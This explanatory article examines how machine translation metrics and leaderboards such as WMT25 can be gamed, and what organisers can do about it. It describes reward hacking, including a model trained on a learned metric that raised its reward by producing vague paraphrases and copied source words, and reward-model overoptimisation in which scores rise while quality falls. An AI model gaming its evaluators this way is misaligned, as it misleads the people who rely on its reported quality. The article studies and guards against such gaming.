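# Gaming of machine translation leaderboards and metrics, and the safeguards against it

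## How translation competitions are run and scored

Researchers compare machine translation systems largely through shared tasks, competitions in which all teams translate the same test set and the organisers rank the results. The main ones take place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which began in 2006 as a workshop. Rankings are based on human judges, automatic metrics (programs that score translations), or both.

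A metric only approximates human judgement, so a system can climb an automatic ranking without a matching improvement in its translations. At the 2025 edition, WMT25, one entry led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it lower in most of those pairs. Following one competition from start to finish, and noting what the scores are used to decide at each step, helps show how this can happen within the rules.

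### WMT25 from start to finish

WMT25 hosted ten shared tasks, including the general translation task, which tests systems on several kinds of everyday text. Under the call from WMT (2025), teams had two weeks to submit translations, from the release of the source texts on 19 June to the deadline on 3 July. Papers describing the systems were due on 14 August.

According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers looked for recent writing where they could, because they wanted texts that systems were unlikely to have been trained on. The English texts were opinion pieces from February 2025, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of YouTube videos, and two chapters of an amateur story posted online in April. From the news, social and speech material, the organisers kept the documents that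 a difficulty-predicting model rated hardest. Most test sets for translation from English contained roughly 37,000 words. For many language pairs, professional agencies translated the texts to provide references, which are human translations that some metrics compare with a system's output. Teams could enter any of 30 language pairs. Human judges would assess about half of these, and the rest would be ranked only automatically.

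Each team ran a script to check its file of translations for gaps, then uploaded the file to a submission site. The site showed entries anonymously because the organisers did not want automatic rankings to circulate early. After the deadline, teams had one week to name a single primary submission, hand in a short description and declare their track. The constrained track was for models with released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and at most 20 billion parameters, and the organisers compared these entries only with one another. All other entries were unconstrained. Thirty-six teams took part, and the organisers brought the total to 60 systems by adding 20 large language models, a dedicated translation model called NLLB, and three online translation services.

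For most language pairs, the organisers then computed five automatic scores for every paragraph, averaged each over the test set, put the averages on a common scale and combined them into one figure per system, the AutoRank, in which 1 is best. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) gave participants the results in August in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that the ranking might favour systems that use reranking (producing many candidate translations and keeping the one that a metric scores highest).

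The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems the human judges would see. In each language pair they took the eight best constrained systems, then added the next best from either track until they had about 18. A system below the cut kept its AutoRank place as its official result. An inflated score could therefore take another system's place in the human evaluation, and in pairs without human evaluation it could stand as the official result. No judge would later correct either effect.

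The judges then worked through tasks that took about an hour each and mixed the output of several systems. They saw the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, because near-identical translations do little to show which system is better. The organisers averaged the scores, tested which differences were statistically significant, and published the official ranking in November, when the conference met in Suzhou. Where a human ranking existed, it replaced the automatic one.

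### What the scores measure

The oldest automatic scores still in use are string metrics. They need no training and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference, on the assumption that a good translation resembles a human one. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two texts share, and chrF counts shared character sequences. At WMT25 the organisers relied on a string metric, the chrF variant chrF++, only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages for which nobody had shown that the newer metrics are reliable.

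A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings of past translations to predict how a person would rate a new one. It usually takes the source text as input as well. COMET is the best-known example. XCOMET, a successor, also marks where the errors are, and MetricX is Google's counterpart. AutoRank included XCOMET and MetricX, both of which can also run without a reference.

Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a reference. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, predicts the human rating from only the source and the translation. That makes it easy to apply to any text, but the input doesn't specify which language the translation should be in. Systems asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic instead, and Kocmi and colleagues remark in the findings that QE metrics would probably miss this kind of error.

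An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to assess a translation as a human judge would. It needs no special training on translation ratings because the prompt sets out what to look for. GEMBA is a family of such prompts. AutoRank uses a version called GEMBA-ESA, which specifies the target language and includes the source and the translation but no reference. The organisers ran it with two models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The results depend on how well the model handles the language. Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic human reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, although human judges placed that reference alone at the top.

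An older, smaller scorer can be more accurate than a newer, larger one. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the 2022 version of CometKiwi, a small model with 550 million parameters, on picking the better of two translations that human raters had scored close together. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%, but from Chinese into English, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 77% to CometKiwi's 59%.

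Human judges at WMT25 followed one of two protocols: MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and ESA for all other pairs.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name (ESA), in which a judge marks each error in the translation as minor or major and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The judge marks the errors first so that they are in view when choosing the score.

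In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professionals mark errors and classify them by type, and a formula converts the errors into a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed a weight of 5 for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse.

### Why organisers rely on metrics, and what follows

Judging translations by hand is slow. For English–Japanese, the WMT25 findings list 7,182 judgements at an average of 89.2 seconds each, or about 178 hours for 18 systems and the human reference. The same calculation for all 14 language pairs that used ESA gives about 2,100 hours. Another 25 systems had translated the English–Japanese texts, and judging them too would have more than doubled the time for that pair. A metric can score every entry on every text soon after submissions close, and a team can rerun it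 the next day to see whether its latest change helped.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* that automatic metrics often correlate only modestly with quality and are less accurate for the strongest systems. They add that metrics are open to reward hacking, in which a system exploits faults in a score instead of getting better at the task.

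Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A metric that predicts human ratings well on ordinary translations will still be wrong about some unusual ones. If a team generates a hundred candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner will tend to be a good translation, but the metric will also tend to overestimate its quality. Gehrmann makes the same point about training, where a model of human preferences may work well on typical text but diverge from those preferences on kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

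WMT25 did little to discourage teams from optimising for metrics, and in some ways helped them do it. The call recommended COMET for testing systems during development, and the organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data so that teams could filter it. The rules also allowed quality estimation, which nine teams reported using in their systems, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which eleven reported using. MBR decoding chooses the candidate translation that is on average most similar, by some metric, to the other candidates.

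### What counts as gaming

Gaming a metric means raising a system's score more than its translation quality, whether or not anyone intended to or broke a rule. This definition covers three situations that call for different responses from an organiser.

An entrant can deliberately exploit a flaw in a metric by submitting a kind of bad output that they know it scores highly. In the findings, Kocmi and colleagues checked an obvious candidate, the untranslated source text. This fails with CometKiwi, which gave the copied source 0.23 and the human reference 0.55.

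In most documented cases, though, a team optimises towards a metric, as the rules allow, and the score rises more than the quality does. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the entry that led WMT25's automatic ranking, is the likeliest recent example. Its developers trained it on a signal that combined a larger version of XCOMET with a GEMBA judge, both close relatives of metrics in AutoRank. Kocmi and colleagues say only that this may explain why the system did less well with human judges. Their caution is right, since a ranking cannot separate the effect of that training from everything else about a system. The entry was still strong, and human judges placed it first among constrained systems in ten language pairs. A ban on optimising towards metrics might well have reduced the quality of its translations somewhat, as well as the inflation in its score.

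The third situation is an accidental advantage from the way the organisers compute the score. AutoRank's metrics assessed one paragraph at a time. Kocmi and colleagues concede in the preliminary ranking that this may have inflated the scores of systems that translated each paragraph separately and ignored the links between them. For the speech texts, the metrics relied on an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, so a system could lose points for recovering what the speaker had really said.

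A less clear case comes from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which describes an LLM judge that uses no reference translation. The judge gave human translations an average rank of 1.3 where translators had corrected machine output, and 13.3 where they had started from scratch. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may give higher scores to wording that stays close to the source. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

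### The organiser's decisions, in order

The organizers of a translation competition have to settle the points below, roughly in this order. The call for the 2026 edition (WMT, 2026) differs from WMT25 on several of them.

1. Who may enter, and what teams must disclose about their methods. WMT25 asked for an abstract of at least one page. WMT26 replaced it with a questionnaire about the model and accepted no entry without one.
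2. Which texts to use, and whether to pay for references. WMT26 planned to leave many language pairs without a reference, which rules out string metrics there and leaves only scores that can run without one.
3. Which metrics to use, how to combine them, and how much to reveal before the deadline. A team that knows the metric can train on it.
4. What the automatic ranking may decide. For WMT26 the organisers planned to put every primary submission before human judges, apart from broken ones and perhaps the weakest unconstrained ones if numbers were extreme. They meant to make this affordable through dynamic sampling. In the version that Zouhar and colleagues propose, systems near the top of the interim ranking receive more of the judgements.
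5. Which protocol the judges follow, and how many judgements each system receives. WMT26 planned a contrastive evaluation, in which a judge assesses several translations of the same text together.
6. What to publish, and when. The WMT25 organisers released their automatic ranking about three months before the human one. For WMT26 they announced that they would release no preliminary automatic ranking at all.

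## Raising a word-overlap score without translating better

The best-documented ways to inflate a translation score involve BLEU, the string metric that most developers relied on in the 2000s and early 2010s. The documented cases involve statistical systems, which preceded neural ones, and learned metrics have since replaced BLEU in most of WMT's automatic rankings. The cases are still worth studying because BLEU is simple enough to calculate by hand, so one can see exactly where a gain in score comes from.

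### How BLEU is computed

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU as a quick stand-in for human judges. For each n from one to four, BLEU computes the share of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in a system's output that also occur in a reference. These four shares are the precisions p₁ to p₄.

If the reference translation is "The cat is on the mat", a simple count of matching words would give the output "the the the the the the the" a perfect score, because every word in the output occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the output scores 2/7 for single words.

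Precision alone would also favour very short output. The two words "of the" match perfectly whenever the reference contains them, however much of the sentence is missing. To prevent this, BLEU multiplies the precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference. If a system produces 90 words where the reference has 100, the penalty is exp(1 − 100/90) = 0.895, and the system loses about a tenth of its score. Longer output incurs no separate penalty, because surplus words that match nothing already lower the precisions. The fourth root makes the combined precision a geometric mean, so a low value at any one length pulls down the whole score. (With several references, programs differ in which length they use for r, one reason why BLEU scores from different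 software may not be comparable.)

Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Even good translations score far below the maximum, because two translators rarely choose the same words. On one set of news stories, a human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two.

### Scrambled sentences with the same score

BLEU checks whether short word sequences match a reference, but not where they appear in the sentence. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how much freedom this leaves to reorder a translation without lowering its score. Their example is a machine translation of 18 words, counting punctuation marks, that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 15/18, 10/17, 5/16 and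 3/15, with a geometric mean of about 0.42. One of the references is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty.

Ten of the 17 pairs of neighbouring words match a reference. The seven that do not match divide the sentence into eight blocks, and rearranging the blocks breaks none of the matches. All 8! = 40,320 orderings of the blocks therefore score at least as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". In general, a translation of k words with b matching pairs has (k − b)! such orderings. If only eight pairs had matched, there would have been 10! = 3,628,800. Poorer translations tend to have more of these orderings because fewer of their pairs match. The number exceeded 10⁷³ for some sentences from a strong system of the time.

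A system can also change words that appear in none of the references without lowering its score. For example, "When" and "taken" are in none of them, so it could replace these words with "black" and "helicopters".

Scrambling a translation usually leaves its BLEU score unchanged, which shows how much quality a system can lose without a drop in BLEU. Scrambling alone would not raise a system's ranking, and nobody would enter scrambled text in a competition. But a method that looks only for more matches can make translations that much worse without lowering its score.

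### The 2005 NIST evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a yearly evaluation that used both BLEU and human judges. In 2005, the Arabic–English entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared a sentence from this entry with one from the system that BLEU ranked second. In the reference, an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference. The judges' favourite had "will not attend", which earned no credit. The other system's sentence left out the boycott but had a similar number of matches. The judges gave it 2 and 3 out of 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning comes across), against 4 and 5 for the favourite.

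Across the seven plotted entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy (R² = 0.14). The figure was 87% when the entry the judges liked best was excluded. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same data, most of which had been adjusted to score well on BLEU.

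So BLEU may have undervalued wording that differed from the references, or the adjustment may have raised the other scores above what the translations deserved. Seven data points are too few to tell which, and both may be true. A follow-up experiment by Callison-Burch and colleagues could not separate the two explanations either. They compared Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, with statistical systems, at least one of which they had tuned to BLEU. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

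"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" recommended keeping BLEU for tracking changes to a single system, for comparing systems of similar design and, until a better metric was available, for tuning.

### Moving words from one sentence to another

Even comparisons between versions of one system can mislead, as Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues found in their own work (*Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, 2008). This happens because BLEU computes its brevity penalty once for the whole test set, so surplus words in one place can make up for missing words in another. Papineni and colleagues chose this design because a penalty for each sentence would have punished small deviations in short sentences too harshly.

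Suppose a test set has two sentences, each with a 20-word reference. A system writes 30 words for the first and 10 for the second. Its translations and the references both total 40 words, so there is no penalty for short output, even though half of the second sentence may be missing.

Chiang and colleagues saw the effect with an Arabic–English system that had to translate both newswire and weblogs. They tuned one version to newswire, one to weblogs, and a third to a mixture of the two.

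| Test text | BLEU, one version for both genres | BLEU, a separate version for each genre |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 16.8 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 30.4 |

The separate versions scored higher than the mixed version on each genre but lower on the two combined. The mixed version's output was 14% longer than the reference on newswire and 13% shorter on weblogs. On weblogs alone, the penalty for short output multiplies the score by about 0.86, but the output over the whole test set was only 3% short, so the multiplier was 0.97. The mixed version also produced more of its text in newswire, the easier genre, where more words match, which raised the pooled precisions.

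The same property can make a significance test unreliable. One common test replaced the sentences in one system's output with another system's, one at a time, and checked whether BLEU rose or fell. BLEU doesn't penalize a single short sentence among longer ones, so every short sentence could look like an improvement even if a full set of them would incur a heavy penalty. In one comparison, each of two versions scored significantly better than the other on this test.

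Chiang and colleagues proposed a fix, which is to credit no sentence with more words than its reference has. In the formula for BP, c becomes the sum over all sentences of min(cᵢ, rᵢ), where cᵢ and rᵢ are the lengths of the i-th sentence in the output and in the reference. In the two-sentence example, this gives 20 + 10 = 30 words against 40, and a penalty of 0.72. When they retuned the Arabic–English versions with this stricter score, the separate versions scored higher on each genre and on the two combined. China's national evaluation adopted the revised metric the same year, according to *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009).

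### Tuning a system to BLEU

Developers could benefit from these weaknesses without knowing about them. A statistical system scores each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features, such as how natural the wording is in the target language, and the weights determine which candidate the system chooses. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method of picking the weights that give the best result on the evaluation metric itself, which became the standard approach.

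*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) outlines the procedure. The program starts with a set of candidate translations for each sentence of a development text and works out how the metric score would change as each weight varies. The highest-ranked candidate for a sentence changes only at certain values of a weight, so the program can cover the whole range exactly. It combines the results for all the sentences and keeps the setting with the best score. If a feature can be used to exploit the metric, the search may well find it.

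Chiang and colleagues raised a system's BLEU score without improving its translations by giving it rules that let it skip source words, while tuning set how often it used them. The system skipped 7.7% of the words in the test set, and its score rose significantly, from 39.3 to 40.1. Some of the omissions were right, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, but others lost content. Where the reference read "urban construction becomes new hotspot for foreign investment in qinghai", the output mentioned neither the construction nor Qinghai.

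To find out how much text a system could omit without significantly lowering its BLEU score, they built a version that could only keep or drop whole sentences. It translated each sentence separately, so dropping one could not improve any other. This version left out sentences containing 8.6% of the words and scored 39.1 BLEU, not significantly below the original 39.3. Under the stricter penalty, it scored clearly lower than the original, 34.5 compared with 36.9. After they tuned it again with that penalty, it dropped no sentences from the test set.

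When NIST (2008) announced a new series of evaluations of metrics, it observed that systems optimised for a metric "fail in the same respects that the metrics fail".

By 2011 several metrics agreed with human rankings more closely than BLEU did, yet most developers still tuned their systems to BLEU. In WMT11's *Invitation-only Task* (2011), the workshop's organisers invited metric developers to test whether tuning to a better metric would improve translations. Every team received the same Urdu–English system and development text, tuned the system's weights to its own metric, and returned translations of 883 test sentences.

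In *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2011) report that people compared translations from eight versions of a system in pairs. The version tuned to BLEU won or tied 79% of its comparisons, and six others won or tied between 68% and 77%. The last, tuned to a metric called ROSE, won or tied only 5% because its output was far too long and full of errors. The organisers suspected a fault in the implementation.

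A metric's agreement with human rankings had poorly predicted these results. On translations from European languages into English, TESLA-F had an average correlation of 0.86 with the human rankings, compared with 0.69 for BLEU and 0.70 for ROSE, but the version tuned to TESLA-F won or tied only 68% of its comparisons.

This was a small pilot, and its results are weak evidence that BLEU was the best target. Judges called 38% of the comparisons a tie, and if only outright wins count, the TESLA-F and BLEU versions are equal at 28%. The translations were also poor enough that judges may have struggled to tell them apart. TESLA's developers later repeated the experiment with three European language pairs, and the judges noticed a difference in quality between the two kinds of tuning.

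Chiang and colleagues had already found one reason why a metric can agree with human judges and still be a bad target. They designed a metric with an adjustable penalty for surplus words and tested it on entries from the 2007 workshop. Its correlation with human judgements was 71.6% when it penalised surplus words and 78.9% when it gave unlimited credit for them. Tuning a system to the second version would have encouraged it to pad its output. They attributed the result to the small number of systems in the data and suggested adding a few deliberately bad ones with very short or very long translations. An organiser can run the same check with little effort before adopting any metric.

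### Extra words that made a system look faster

Length caused a similar problem in simultaneous speech translation, where a system starts translating before the speaker has finished. Competitions in this field measure delay as well as quality. The 2021 shared task at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) sorted systems into low, medium and high latency by a measure called Average Lagging (AL), then ranked them by BLEU. If AL understated a system's delay, the system could compete in a faster class than it belonged in.

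AL compares the system with an ideal translator that keeps pace with the speaker, producing its words at even intervals from the moment the speech begins:

AL = (1/τ) × the sum, for i = 1 to τ, of (dᵢ − oᵢ)

oᵢ = (i − 1) × T / R

Here dᵢ is how much of the speech the system has received when it produces its i-th word, oᵢ is when the ideal translator produces its i-th word, T is the length of the speech, and R is the number of words in the reference. The sum stops at word τ, the first the system produces after the speech ends.

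An earlier version of the formula divided by the length of the system's output instead of R. Ma, Dousti and colleagues (2020), in *SimulEval*, showed that this gave negative delays to systems that stopped too early, and the reference length replaced it. The change created the opposite problem, which Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, identified. If a system writes more words than the reference contains, its i-th word corresponds to an earlier point in the speech than the ideal translator's i-th word does, so the system appears to be further ahead than it is. Their repair, Length-Adaptive Average Lagging (LAAL), uses whichever text is longer, with H as the length of the system's output:

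oᵢ = (i − 1) × T / max(H, R)

Suppose a system translates a 10-second speech with a 10-word reference, staying two seconds behind the speaker. If it produces one word a second, its AL is 2 seconds. If it uses twice as many words to convey the same content, it produces one every half second, but AL still compares it with an ideal translator that produces one a second. The system produces word 17 at 10 seconds, when the speech ends, while the ideal translator would produce it at 16 seconds. Averaged over the 17 words, AL is −2 seconds, as if the system were translating before the speaker spoke. LAAL is 2 seconds in both cases.

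Real systems pad much less than this. In one English–Spanish sentence that Papi and colleagues worked through, the delay was 198 milliseconds by AL, 707 by LAAL, and 846 when each output word was matched to the right reference word. Across a full test set, the same system wrote up to 1.6 words too many per sentence on average, and its delay was 117 to 283 milliseconds higher by LAAL than by AL. Switching from AL to LAAL also reversed the order of two other systems at one setting. The first was 11 milliseconds faster than the second by AL and 92 milliseconds slower by LAAL.

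LAAL is still biased. Organisers usually cut the recordings into sentences beforehand, so a system can produce the rest of its translation as soon as a segment ends. In live use, it would first have to wait to be sure the sentence was over. Polák, Papi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Late Than Never* that AL and LAAL both include the first word produced after the segment ends in the average. Their replacement, YAAL, counts only words produced before that point.

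Some systems produce most of their translation after that point, which makes any such average unreliable. Polák and colleagues set aside 22 of the 68 system runs on the IWSLT 2022 test set for this reason. They also found that the five official latency measures at IWSLT 2023 ranked the entries in substantially different orders.

### Where string metrics still rank systems

Kocmi and colleagues based the automatic ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai at WMT25 on chrF++ alone. Because chrF++ also measures how much of the reference the output covers, dropping sentences lowers the score more than it does under BLEU. A correct synonym still gets little credit if its spelling differs from the reference word.

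Word-overlap scores are also used in the WMT26 task on eleven low-resource languages of north-eastern India (one of them counted twice because it has two scripts). According to *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026), the organisers report BLEU, chrF++, COMET and other scores side by side, but publish no official ranking and name no winner. Teams can still rank themselves, and Dhawan and colleagues print in bold each score on which their entry was the best in the task.

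The team also used a string score to choose its entry. It prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, with example translations, and tried 16 combinations of examples for each language and direction. It scored each combination on 50 development sentences and submitted the one with the highest chrF. For Kokborok into English, chrF++ fell from 86.3 on the development sentences to 41.6 on the official test. Picking the best of 16 results on so few sentences inflates the winner's score somewhat, but a gap this large is probably due more to the development sentences themselves, which came from the same training collection as the examples in the prompts.

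## Optimising a system towards a learned metric

Dhawan and colleagues used chrF to choose one set of examples for a whole language. Many WMT teams now use a learned metric similarly, to choose a translation for each sentence or paragraph. According to *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the top systems in recent general translation tasks chose among candidate translations this way, either while translating the test set or while preparing training data.

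Developers can optimise a system towards a metric in four ways. QE reranking and MBR decoding use the metric during translation, while reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected translations use it during training.

### Choosing among candidates

A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, so a program can draw many different translations of the same text from it at random. QE reranking then takes three steps:

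1. Draw N candidate translations of the source text.
2. Score each candidate with a QE metric.
3. Output the candidate with the highest score.

Because no step needs a reference, a team can do this on a test set whose references the organisers keep secret.

MBR decoding makes it possible to use a reference-based metric such as COMET without a reference. The other candidates stand in for the human translation, and each candidate's score is its average similarity to them:

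score(h) = (1/M) × the sum, for m = 1 to M, of u(h, hₘ)

Here u is the metric, and h₁ to h_M are the translations that stand in for references. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose a system produces three candidates: "The minister cancelled the meeting" (A), "The minister called off the meeting" (B) and "The minister moved the meeting" (C). The metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.6. A then averages 0.80, B 0.75 and C 0.65, so the system outputs A. (Programs often compare each candidate with itself too, which rarely changes the order.) If the minister had moved the meeting, the system might well still output A, because the method relies on agreement among the candidates and two of the three share the mistake. MBR decoding also requires more computation than QE reranking, with about 10,000 metric scores for a hundred candidates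 instead of 100.

### Training with a metric

In reinforcement learning, the metric's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used it to improve translation into and out of less common languages, with a reward based on MetricX. At each step the model draws a group of eight translations of one sentence, the metric scores them, and the program computes an "advantage" for each:

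Aₖ = (rₖ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four translations score −2, −3, −3 and −4, the mean is −3 and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the first translation more probable and the last less probable. To keep the changes small, it gives an output no further credit once its probability has moved by 20% in the right direction, and it applies a penalty if the model moves far from its original version. After training, the model translates in a single pass without the metric.

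*PEGRL* (2026) proves that, for a model learning to edit its own translations, rewarding the final score has the same effect as rewarding the improvement on a shared first draft, because the formula subtracts the group's mean.

Fine-tuning on selected translations is simpler. For one of their comparison systems, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to reproduce it. Teams can also filter existing translations. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) used a metric to pick the best 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small model on them.

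Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for any case where a system is evaluated with the same metric that shaped it, or a related one. They expect more distortion when the metric is used to select the final output than when it only influences training.

### Why the score rises faster than the quality

A simple model shows where the distortion comes from. For each candidate, write

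S = Q + E

where S is the metric's score, Q is the true quality and E is the metric's error, all measured from the average of the system's candidates. Suppose that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The variance of S is then 2, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of N values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is on average 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. (*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for any N.) Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the average score of the winning candidate, which is 2.18 for the best of 10 and 3.55 for the best of 100.

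Since Q and E have the same distribution and contribute equally to S, a high score is on average half quality and half error. The best of 10 is therefore only 1.09 better in quality, and the best of 100 only 1.77. If the variances differ, the share of the gain that is real is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training much as a metric scores translations.

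The metric in this example is unbiased, in that its errors average zero over all candidates. They don't average zero over the winners, because a candidate is more likely to win if the metric overestimates it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once someone selects the option with the best estimate. Shrinking the estimates, here by halving every score, corrects the estimated gain but does not change which candidate wins.

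A larger test set does not remove the inflation either. The metric's errors tend to cancel out across sentences when a system ignores the metric, but reranking by the metric makes the error of the chosen translation positive on average for every sentence.

Optimising a system towards a metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose two teams start from equally good systems. The first reranks 100 candidates with the organisers' metric and gains 1.77 in quality. The second improves its system without using any metric and gains 2.5 in quality. On the organisers' metric, the first team gains 3.55 and the second gains 2.5, so the weaker system ranks first. Kocmi and colleagues warned of this bias when they released WMT25's preliminary ranking.

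### Checking with a second metric

A natural precaution is to optimise with one metric and evaluate with another. This works if the two metrics' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that the second metric's score is S₂ = Q + E₂, where E₂ also has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with E. On average, the winner's error on the second metric will be half its error on the first. For the best of 10, the average score on the second metric is 1.09 + 0.54, or about 1.63.

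| Candidates | True gain in quality | Gain on the metric used for selection | Gain on a related metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.18 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 2.66 |

The second metric removes only half of the inflation. In the example of the two teams, it would give 2.66 to the team that reranked and 2.5 to the better team. Both metrics would then rank the teams in the wrong order, and an organiser who consulted both might take this as confirmation that the order was right.

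A correlation of 0.5 between errors is plausible. In this model it implies a correlation of 0.75 between the two metrics' scores, which is what Pombal and colleagues measured between COMET and BLEURT, another learned metric, on individual translations. The match is partly a coincidence, since a correlation across a whole test set also reflects how much the sentences differ in difficulty. But there is good reason to expect shared errors because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data.

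### Where the model fails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a metric's errors are independent of quality, the correlation between score and quality is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the quality. The share of a gain in score that reflects better quality is therefore ρ². If the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.71.

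Measured correlations vary widely around 0.71. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, lists WMT26 results for how well score differences between translations of the same text match differences in human ratings. The correlation is 0.43 for the 2022 version of CometKiwi and 0.74 for the best LLM judges. By the formula, about 18% of a gain in CometKiwi's score would be real, compared with 55% for the best judges. Both percentages are probably too low, because errors in the human ratings weaken the correlations. With normal distributions, a team would need about 170 candidates with CometKiwi to match the improvement it could get from 10 with the best judge.

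These correlations come from the output of many different systems. Candidates from a single strong system usually differ less in quality, so more of the variation in their scores comes from error in the metric.

A metric's errors may also be correlated with quality. If error and quality have equal variances, half of any gain in score is still a real gain in quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that, for normal distributions, raising the score keeps raising quality as long as quality varies more than error does. If error varies more, raising the score can lower quality. For example, a metric might underrate excellent translations and overrate poor ones, giving a correlation of −0.6 between error and quality. With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, each extra point of score would then come with a loss of about 0.08 in quality.

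The assumption most likely to fail is that large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a text of average quality that the metric overrates by 10 points, far above what any ordinary candidate would score. Such a text appears in about 10% of groups of 10 and 63% of groups of 100, and is selected whenever it appears. Going from 10 candidates to 100 would raise the selected candidate's average score from 2.9 to 7.6 but reduce the gain in quality from 0.98 to 0.65.

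Gao and colleagues observed a rise and fall of this kind in experiments with language models that answer instructions. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of a human judge, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose, peaked and then declined, both when they picked the best of n answers and when they used reinforcement learning. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the smaller models' training data. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

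A translation system trained on a learned metric may raise its score without translating better. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes training with GRPO on a learned metric alone, where the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. A fall in BLEU is weak evidence by itself, but the outputs also included vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. The remedy was to add BLEU to the reward.

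Reinforcement learning and reranking also differ in which of the metric's errors they can exploit. Reranking can exploit any overestimate, even one that occurs on a single sentence. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what scores highly on many sentences, so it should pick up the metric's systematic errors more than its random ones. The systematic errors are also the ones a related metric is most likely to share.

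### What teams gain from it

Teams that optimise towards a metric can reply that even half of a large gain is worth having. In the simple model, choosing the best of 10 improves quality by more than one standard deviation, with no change to the translation system. Relying on the system's own probabilities instead is a poor alternative. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, found only a vague relation between a translation's probability and its quality. When they used MBR decoding with BLEURT, human evaluators rated the translations significantly higher, even though BLEU scores tended to go down.

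A learned metric also lets a team draw on thousands of past human ratings while a system runs. No team could hire people to compare 10 versions of every sentence at that stage. Gehrmann recounts that before learned metrics, researchers used word-overlap scores as rewards, and the models learned to produce the right words but not fluent text. Rewards based on meaning greatly reduced the problem.

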